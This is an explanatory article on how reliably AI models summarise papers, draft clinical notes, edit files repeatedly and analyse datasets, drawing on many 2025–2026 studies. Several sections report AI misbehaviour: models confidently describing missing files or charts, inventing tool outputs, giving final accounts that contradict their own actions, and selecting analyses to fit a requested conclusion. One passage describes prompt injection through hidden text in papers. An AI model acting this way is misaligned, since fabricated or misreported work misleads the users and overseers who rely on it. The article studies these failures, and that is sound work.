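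But abstracts may not be as cautious as Grawitch assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If that is right, a medical summary that goes further than the abstract is exaggerating a claim that was probably already stronger than the one in the discussion. The ratings come from a single model, so they need checking.

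Readers also interpret the same wording differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Some conclusions were unqualified, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and others were hedged or in the past tense. Laypeople thought the unqualified claims applied more widely, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than the laypeople. Specialists may mentally restore the limits that a summary has dropped, which outsiders are less likely to do.

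Grawitch is right that the rates in the table don't measure false statements, but the narrower standard seems right for someone reviewing 60 papers. She needs to know what each paper found to judge how broadly the evidence as a whole applies. If the model has already generalised each paper's findings, she can no longer tell which came from older adults and which from students, or which trials lasted eight weeks.

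### Do newer models still do it?

Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. He tested only one article and calls the result anecdotal.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, provide much more evidence, although they measured a slightly different kind of distortion. They looked for changes in how certain a claim sounds, such as "may cause" becoming "causes". An LLM judge compared each original with the model's version. Its verdicts matched the average opinion of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator's did, but the annotators often disagreed with each other, so these judgements are noisy.

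In one test, models rewrote single scientific findings as news. GPT-5.4 changed the level of certainty in 46% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Gemini made the claim stronger in 50% of cases and weaker in 20%, while GPT-5.4 made it stronger in 15% and weaker in 31%. News writing probably encourages bold claims, but journalists' versions of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. Belem and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists may have had more context.

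In a test closer to what the insomnia researcher wants, Belem and colleagues had five models summarise 500 academic abstracts as if for a literature review. The models changed the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims, and strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most lopsided, strengthening 21% of claims and weakening about 2%. These were mostly small, inexpensive models, and nobody has fully checked the judge's verdicts on whole documents against people's. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any recent Claude model is safe because Claude did well in the 2025 study.

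*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5 similarly often inflated the strength of evidence when answering clinical questions. Asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 stated that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of the correct "no evidence".

Belem and colleagues found that asking models to preserve meaning and avoid unsupported content reduced the distortions but left the bias towards stronger claims. Explicitly asking them to preserve the original certainty made overstatement and understatement roughly equally common. Even with all three instructions, about 40% of the rewritten findings sounded either more certain or less certain than the originals. Studies disagree about the best temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters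 and Chin-Yee found fewer generalisations at zero, the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion there.

### Notes written by AI scribes

AI scribes turn a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a draft clinical note. These notes are summaries with a fairly definite purpose, so errors are easier to define than in a general summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. The consultations were recordings and transcripts made with actors or for research, plus 40 that the team wrote, so no real patients were involved.

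Models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through the notes 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618, many of them duplicates, and one way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors. At least one error appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

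The errors were concentrated in information about allergies and medication, and in invented details of the patient's identity. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible by phone, yet the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. In another consultation, the doctor explicitly withdrew a treatment, but two scribes recorded it as given.

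The scribes had no access to patient records, which many hospitals would supply. The rate falls to 24.8% if we exclude invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented. The rate was highest, at 43.4%, for the recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, so the consultations written by the team did not inflate the overall rate.

Fox's contact address is at Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI output and would benefit if buyers believed that scribes need checking. Fox and colleagues say they tested none of their own products, and have released their prompts and all 618 findings. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings in a blind check, and a clinician with no role in the study upheld 12 of 12.

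Those checks suggest that the errors are real, but they don't establish that 31.3% is the true error rate. The physician also reviewed nine possible errors that the models had rejected and judged all nine to be genuine. The models had been told to reject any possible error they could defensibly excuse. When Fox and colleagues gave one of them a more lenient standard for accepting errors in a fifth of the notes, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of those notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

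This helps explain why audits of scribes disagree so much about omissions. Fox and colleagues classified 23% of their errors as omissions. They describe earlier audits in which the share was 76% (Anderson and colleagues, who tested five products) and 86% (Kernberg and colleagues, who used ChatGPT-4). Suppose a note leaves out four facts and invents one examination. A reviewer who counts every error will report that 80% are omissions, while one who excuses three of the missing facts as unimportant will report 50%. An invented examination is much harder to excuse, so counting only important errors can lower the share of omissions even when the notes are identical.

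Omissions' share of all errors also depends on how many other errors there are. Counting the notes that have an omission avoids this problem, and the studies nearly agree by that measure. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues, whose physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes, found them in 18%. Differences between products probably affect the share too. Biro and colleagues applied one method to two AI scribes and found that omissions made up 54% of one's errors and 83% of the other's.

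Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. They also cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the human notes higher on every measure.

### Where models do well

Models have come much closer to experts at short summaries of research. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), each specialist wrote 200 to 300 words on a clinical question. Three models answered the same ten questions by searching for papers and summarising their abstracts. The specialists scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had written them. No specialist scored answers to their own question.

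| | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, but with only 50 evaluations, that is weak evidence that they were equally good. The gap in usefulness came close to significance. The specialists chose the human answer as their favourite 26 times out of 50, compared with about 12 expected if they had picked at random among the four answers. They correctly identified the human author 64% of the time. Sonnet lost fewer points than the specialists for fabricated content but more for misinterpreting sources.

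The models were given only abstracts and have since been superseded, so the comparison may understate what current models can do. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) reports the result in its title for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, which summarized an expert consensus on knee rehabilitation in up to 300 words.

A summary's length may matter more than its subject. For *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), the reporter Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics and journalists had four chatbots summarise local government meetings in three American places, running every prompt five times. At about 200 words, every chatbot except Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better summaries than the humans did, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, which just asked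 for a short summary, produced the most accurate results.

In summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots included only around half of the facts in the human summaries, and they hallucinated more. People took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the chatbots took about a minute. Because the human summaries were the standard for comparison, some of the missing facts may reflect different choices about what was important. The results are still relevant to the insomnia researcher, because her two pages would be longer than any summary tested. CJR recommends verifying the facts in any summary and using long ones only for background.

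### Asylum interviews

In an asylum case, a fact missing from a summary could put someone in danger. Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has built and tested a tool that summarises interview transcripts, some more than 50 pages long. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes, or 32%, faster than colleagues without one. That implies about 49 minutes per case rather than 72. The caseworkers logged their own cases, and the Home Office describes the pilot as small.

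Specialists read every summary before caseworkers received it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. The 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time. The Home Office found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions, but caseworkers received only summaries that had passed this check, so the pilot can't show what happens when they receive a bad one. Among users who answered a survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. Some users said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from.

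The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, with far less checking. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, found that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked, or 22%, had failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failure in live use may not mean the same thing as a removal in the pilot.

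An MP asked how the Home Office prevents faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, and the minister replied that the tool is an aid and cannot decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Caseworkers can still read the full transcript and may notice what the summary lacks, but the tool saves time largely by reducing that reading. Illingworth points out that asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. The person most likely to notice that it omits a threat or an arrest therefore cannot point this out.

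## What goes wrong with long files, repeated edits and files the model never read?

Some of the asylum transcripts are more than 50 pages long, and models tend to make more mistakes as a file gets longer, even when they receive every page. They can also damage a file by editing it repeatedly, and they sometimes describe files they never received.

### Why longer files cause more mistakes

A model generates each word by weighing the tokens in its context window, and a longer file contains more passages that look relevant but aren't. In 2023, researchers found that models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long input, a problem known as "lost in the middle". Models have since become much better at finding one stated fact in a long file.

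Finding the fact doesn't guarantee a right answer, though. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by inserting irrelevant essays between the evidence and the question. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, sometimes failed problems they could solve without the essays, even when they had retrieved all the evidence accurately. Larger models probably cope better with the added text.

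Counting or combining facts is harder still. If the insomnia researcher asks how many people took part in the lamp trial, the answer is in one place and a search will probably find it. If she asks how many of the 60 trials let participants take sleeping pills, no paper states the answer. The model has to find the right passage in each paper, interpret it and keep an accurate tally. Suppose it is right about each paper 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it is right about all 60 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 55%. (Two mistakes might cancel out and leave the total correct, but her list of trials would still be wrong.)

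*Oolong* (2025) tests models on questions like this. Each judgement is simple, but the model has to make many of them and then count the results, compare users or track changes over time. Models did worse as the input grew. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), with 128,000 tokens of documents, the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 92.3% on facts from single documents and 75.5% on questions that combined several. Qwen3-Next-80B's score on the combined questions fell from 92.6% with 32,000 tokens to 80.8% with 128,000 and 59.6% with 200,000.

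Some failures occur because the model runs out of output tokens before it finishes answering. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on counting records in inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. At that length, when the correct count was one, the model was right 22 times out of 30 if it answered directly, but only 14 times if it reasoned first. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens before finishing, usually while repeating the same phrases. A higher limit might have prevented some of these failures.

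Splitting up the work seems to help. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports 28% to 43% accuracy on 174 tasks when models had to combine the full records themselves. They did better when an earlier step had condensed the records into a tally. Part of the improvement came from inputs that were too long for the context window, but models also did better on the 94 tasks that fit. The insomnia researcher could do something similar by asking for one row per paper and counting the rows in a spreadsheet.

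These low scores come mostly from open models that are weaker than the best commercial ones. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found that a long file doesn't require a long context. They stored the file outside the context window, let the model open parts of it with commands, and regularly condensed the record of what it had done. This kept the context to roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, and accuracy fell little or not at all. Their tests included questions whose evidence was spread across several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, and a task that involved recovering 32 numbers scattered through a text. Selective reading is also cheaper, since on three open models each generated token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context as with a 16,000-token one.

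That result compares two ways of reading, so it doesn't show that either is free of mistakes. *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, partly conflicts with it, concluding that giving a model the whole book can "easily outperform" several rounds of searching, provided the model can handle that much text. Accuracy fell as the books got longer, whether the model received the whole book, the results of one search, or the results of several. The two studies used different models and reading tools, and a question about a novel may depend on more of the text than a question about a company report. Anyone with a long file can try both methods on a few questions whose answers they already know.

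### What 20 edits do to a file

Once the insomnia researcher has her table, she will probably keep asking for changes to it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied what happens to a file over a long series of such requests. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. It has 310 sets of files. Each set is based on a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and also includes related documents that the edits don't require.

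Scoring an edit normally means writing out the correct result by hand. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research avoided this by pairing every edit with one that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so software can measure the damage by comparing the two versions. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

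The comparison depends on meaning rather than wording. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Because the score is a weighted measure of similarity, a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words have disappeared, although Laban and colleagues describe it as a loss of 25% of the document's content.

The 19 models tested lost half the content on average over 20 edits, and the best three lost about 25%. The table shows these three and two others. The "Predicted after 20" column gives the score each model would have had if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

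| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Predicted after 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% | 72% |

Gemini kept 96.8% after one round trip of two edits. If it lost the same share on each of ten round trips, it would keep 72% (0.968^10). It actually kept 80.9%, and the other four models also did better than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that some files are much easier than others. Suppose half the files lose nothing on each round trip and the other half lose 6.4%. The average after one round trip is still 96.8%, but after ten it is 76% rather than 72%, because the easy files remain intact. The model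 also had to repeat some edits, since most sets of files had fewer than ten different ones, and it may have already done most of the damage those edits were likely to cause.

The losses slowed but didn't stop. When Laban and colleagues continued to 100 edits with some of the models, GPT-5.4 fell below 60% and showed no sign of levelling off. Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were about 16 points apart after 20.

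The damage was more sudden than these averages suggest. In most round trips, a good model returned the file nearly intact, but then its score fell by 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Such large losses accounted for 86% of Gemini's total damage. A user who finds the table in good order after three edits has therefore learned little about whether the fourth will damage it. As models improve, the damage also shifts from mostly deleted content to mostly content that is still there but wrong. After such an edit, the insomnia table could still have all 60 rows, with some of the sample sizes changed.

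Python code was the exception. Seventeen of the 19 models still scored at least 98% on it after 20 edits, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for delegated work. Python was the only one of the 52 kinds of work in which most models reached that level. Gemini reached it in 11. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields where software can verify a result, which makes it easier to reward correct work during training.

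Scores fell more on longer documents, and the gap grew with each edit. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. Irrelevant files in the context window also lowered scores. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. An agent with tools can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone, but all four models did worse with them, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often wrote out files by hand when they could have used code, and reading through the tools gave them two to five times as much input to process. The test also deliberately excludes jobs that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Laban and colleagues acknowledge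 that their agent was not state-of-the-art, so a well-designed commercial one might do better.

DELEGATE-52 measures editing, so it is weak evidence of how accurately a model extracts facts from papers that it leaves unchanged. Editing puts the researcher's table and notes at risk, but not her 60 PDFs. The test probably overstates the danger to a careful user, who would look at the table between edits and keep old copies. It can also miss mistakes that cancel out. If a model converts a ledger to euros at the wrong exchange rate and then converts it back at the same rate, the ledger matches the original and the model gets a perfect score.

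Models have improved quickly. The version of GPT-4o in the test, released 16 months before GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7% after 20 edits. The models that have since replaced those in the table would probably lose less, but to keep 98% of a file after ten round trips, a model could lose only about 0.2% on each one.

### Files the model never received

A model can also confidently summarize a file it never received. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay whose byline names Claude as the writer, lists several ways this can happen. An upload may fail, a scanned PDF may contain no readable text, the software may cut a file short, or a link may lead to a login page. The model often gets no error message, and it can still write something plausible from the file name, the request and what it learned in training.

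In *ChatGPT is a liar* (2025), a user describes uploading a Word document with comments about a cat and her favourite toys. ChatGPT responded with remarks about dogs. When challenged, it said that it couldn't read embedded comments and had answered "too quickly and too confidently". This explanation is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

OpenAI tested the problem more systematically for its GPT-5 system card, a document about a model's safety and behaviour. It removed all the images from a set of questions about charts. An honest model would reply that it couldn't see a chart. OpenAI's o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time (86.7% before rounding, according to Hetzscholdt). The table combines this result with later ones from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and results for two Claude models from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's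 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| | What was missing | Answered as if it were there |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Chart image | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Chart image | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Chart image | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, flexible answer format | Chart image | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, strict answer format | Chart image | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attachment or other expected text | 19% |
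| Claude Mythos Preview | Attachment or other expected text | 6% |

The two companies used different tests, so the figures don't show that Claude is more honest than GPT. Part of the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may also come from a change in reporting, because the later card divides the questions by answer format and the earlier one doesn't. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is more reliable, since OpenAI reports both figures in the same card.

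OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's failures came partly from prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer". The model followed the format instead of reporting that the image was missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the failure rate also rose when the format was flexible. In data extraction, a request for a table with a number in every cell similarly leaves the model no permitted way to report that it never received the paper. The researcher could allow separate entries such as "not reported" and "file not readable".

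GPT-5.2 did better in ordinary use than these tests suggest. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 1.6% of its responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include no missing-image score, but they show that GPT-5.4 asked for further context much less often than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. OpenAI lists this as a weakness when information may be missing.

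Models also invent results when they lack the tools for a task. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that when Anthropic asked models to run code, read files or query databases without the necessary tools, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing a result only 26% of the time, while Mythos Preview avoided it 85% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and users' messages significantly less than earlier models did. It gives no percentage, and another Claude model did the judging.

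### Why training encourages made-up answers

During training, a model produces many answers, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. If the scoring system can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, or a finished report from one that only looks finished, training rewards guessing. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, illustrate this. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer about 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, o4-mini scores two points higher, despite making nearly three times as many mistakes. It would score 47 points lower if a point were deducted for each mistake.

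A reply such as "the attachment appears to be empty" earns no credit from a scorer that looks for a complete summary, just as declining to answer a question earns none. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. The fall from 87% to 9% suggests that the training worked and that a model can usually tell when an image is missing. GPT-5.2's results suggest that later training can undo some of the benefit.

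Anthropic has some evidence that a model can make something up while internally representing it as fabricated. It found cases of this in an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Most of these transcripts came from a group that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common this is.

A partly received file is harder for a model to detect than a missing one. If the software delivers only the first 20 pages of a 30-page paper, and page 20 ends with a complete paragraph, the model may have no sign that anything is missing. The tests with deleted images don't cover this case.

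### What an honest account of the reading would include

Hetzscholdt's essay recommends "ingestion receipts", which record what a system took in. For the 60 insomnia papers, a useful receipt would list every file by name, with its original page count and the number of pages that reached the model. It would identify scans without readable text and any tables, images or comments that the software dropped. It would also show which papers the model read in full, and for which it read only search results or a sub-agent's digest. The researcher might learn that 51 papers arrived complete and the model opened every page, that it only searched another eight for "sleep duration", and that one was blank.

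The software should produce this record from its own logs, because a record the model writes from memory could contain the same made-up details as the summary. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card that, in 0.18% of the training episodes used for comparison with earlier models, Mythos 5.1's final account of its work clearly contradicted what it had done. That rate is low, but the check counted only clear-cut cases. Even a complete log can't establish that the model understood the pages it received.

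### Text in a document that is addressed to the model

Even a file that arrives complete may contain instructions for the model that reads it. Planting them to override the user's request is called prompt injection. An author could put a sentence in tiny white type telling any AI reader to praise the study's methods and play down its limitations. A person would see nothing unusual, but software that extracts the text would pass the sentence to the model. The summary could then be biased in what it emphasises even if every statement in it were true. Models have become better at ignoring such instructions. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a score of 97.8% for resisting attacks hidden in simulated emails, up from 81.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but warns that it can test only attacks it knows about and that it took these from the same data it used for training. The tests also don't measure how easily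 a paper could bias its own summary. Instructions can also cause trouble when nobody meant any harm. Logs of AI tests are full of instructions to models, and a model reviewing them could follow one that it was supposed to describe.

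## Do models reach dependable conclusions when they analyse a dataset?

Even if every paper reaches the model intact and every number in the table is right, the insomnia researcher still has to draw a conclusion from them. That takes many choices, and two competent analysts can choose differently without either being wrong.

In the lamp trial, for example, 14 of the 60 people with the bright lamp dropped out, compared with three of the 60 with the dim one. Suppose the 24-minute difference at eight weeks includes only the people who finished, who gained an average of 40 minutes of sleep with the bright lamp and 16 with the dim one. A second analyst might object that people who left because of headaches are part of the result, and count every dropout as having gained nothing. The average gains would then fall to about 31 and 15 minutes, and the difference to about 15.5.

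Whether that counts as a benefit depends on the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two lamps worked equally well. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the finishers' gains have a standard deviation of 45 minutes, the first analyst gets a p-value of about 0.008 and the second gets about 0.06, so only the first reports a significant benefit, even though both started with data on the same 120 people.

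Exclusions are only the first choice. The analyst also chooses the variables, such as whether to measure sleep by diary or by wrist monitor and whether to adjust for age. Then comes the statistical model, which sets the form of the relationship, and the standard error, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. If an analyst treats 50 nights from one sleeper as 50 independent observations, the standard error will be too small and the result will look more certain than it is. (If a model created some of the variables by labelling texts, its labelling errors come on top of all this.)

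In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, or slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, or nearly triple the odds (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, *ForkSCOPE*, 2026). The teams' prior beliefs had little to do with their results.

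### Five ways of asking the same question

Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with models. They used the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. They used the surveys to test whether ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. In each run, a model received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It had up to an hour to write and run code, and it finished with a report and a verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

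The request came in five versions. The neutral one asked for a rigorous analysis. The sceptical one added that the hypothesis was probably false. The enthusiastic one added that it was true and that the user needed the result for a paper in a top journal. The fourth told the model to search exhaustively for the defensible analysis that most strongly supported the hypothesis. The fifth repeated this in capital letters, with the words "I DONT CARE HOW". All five prohibited made-up data.

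An AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 (67%). The table shows the percentage it rejected.

| | Sceptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic | Told to find support | Urged to find support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
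| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All four | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Sonnet had the fewest rejections under neutral wording, but the auditor was also Sonnet 4.5, and a model may be less likely to reject analyses like its own. Such a bias can't explain the jump from 5% to 48%, since the auditor was the same throughout. Balaji and colleagues, citing the version published in July 2026, give the overall pass rate as 86%, so the auditing or the set of runs may have changed between versions.

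The wording also changed the verdicts. From the sceptical version to the most insistent one, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and by 66 for the programming trial. Auditing narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This is to be expected, because an auditor judges one analysis at a time, and an analysis can be defensible even if the model chose it from dozens because of its answer.

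These gaps show how far a determined user can push a model, not how biased its answers normally are, since few people write prompts like the fifth one. The difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic versions was modest, so the insomnia researcher probably does little harm by mentioning that she expects the lamps to work. Repeatedly asking for another analysis until the result is significant is riskier. Bertran and colleagues warn about this too, although their experiment used a single request per run.

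Runs with identical wording also disagreed. In the election surveys, the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive, depending on the control variables, the type of regression, the standard errors and how the model combined election years.

Bertran and colleagues added the auditor because, in pilot runs, some models wrote confident reports in which every result was invented, and others repeated the published football findings from their training data without analysing the file. The auditor did not reliably notice when a model got the direction backwards, for example by reporting support for a prediction when the effect went the other way. This happened in fewer than 1% of analyses, and a simple program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction fixed these cases.

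Balaji and colleagues later examined the code from 204 of the football runs, all by Sonnet 4.5, to see which choices accompanied which verdicts. The method for calculating standard errors, which few readers would think to ask about, was the strongest predictor, with nearly three times the weight of the next choice. This is a correlation, because the model didn't make its choices at random. Together, the choices predicted less than a third of the variation in verdicts in runs left out of the statistical fit.

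The reports did not fully describe what the code did. From the text alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the choices in the models' analyses, compared with about 53% for the 19 human teams that had shared their code. Models therefore described their methods somewhat more fully than people did, but anyone who wants to know how a model got its answer still has to read the code.

### The same request ten times

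*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a user repeats a neutral request, using 12 years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Cui and Alexander asked six models to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature setting ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

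The estimated relationship varied in sign and size, even at the least random temperature setting. The estimates fell into clusters, and most of the differences arose while the models were preparing the data. For instance, if two records for the same person have the same date, the order in which the code sorts them determines which one counts as the first appointment and which as the reappointment. Models also differed on whether to keep records with no organisation name.

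Most runs still agreed with the human analyst that there was no significant relationship, and only a few could have led a reader to report one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of instability in a model's exact numbers than in its conclusions. It also covers only one dataset, and the models had to write their code without seeing whether it worked. An agent that can inspect its output and try again might do better, or might just have more opportunities to choose among analyses.

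### 150 agents and one stock-market fund

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave such agents a much larger job, modelled on a study in which 164 human teams spent roughly 27 person-years testing six hypotheses about financial markets. They used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade in a large American stock-market fund from 2015 to 2024 and, including price quotes, came to about seven billion rows. Each agent worked in isolation because, in trial runs without isolation, some agents had found and copied the others' work.

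One question was whether trading volume had risen or fallen. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be true, since fewer shares at a higher price can be worth more money. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between agents on that question. Agents that chose the same measure produced almost identical estimates.

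When the question left less room for interpretation, the agents agreed well. Their typical estimate for the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which people offer to buy and sell, was a fall of 6.2% a year. Gao and Xiao got the same figure from 35 agents running OpenAI's models. Much of the disagreement therefore came from questions too vague to have one answer, and a researcher can fix some of that by saying "dollar volume" in the request. Similarly, when Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one of the 29 teams in the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result.

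Models also tend to favour particular methods. 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency with autocorrelation methods, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. To measure volume, 34 of the 35 OpenAI agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A researcher who runs one model ten times could get ten matching answers that reflect the model's usual method more than the data.

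In the second stage, each agent received written reviews from other AI agents and revised its analysis. Of the 150 agents, 42% changed their measure, but the changes went in no consistent direction and the spread of estimates stayed almost the same.

In the third stage, the agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread then shrank by 80% to 99%. The details suggest that this came from copying rather than the kind of agreement experts reach. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good reason to prefer one measure, most of the switching should have gone one way. Gao and Xiao used simple prompts and one round of review, so a better-designed discussion might work. Until somebody shows that it does, agreement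 between agents that have read each other's work is poor evidence that they are right.

### Testing an agent on scrambled data

Another way to test an agent is to give it data with nothing to find in it. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) does this by shuffling each column of a dataset independently. If the insomnia researcher did this to a spreadsheet of patients, each patient's lamp would no longer be related to that patient's sleep. An agent that still found a benefit would be responding to something other than the data.

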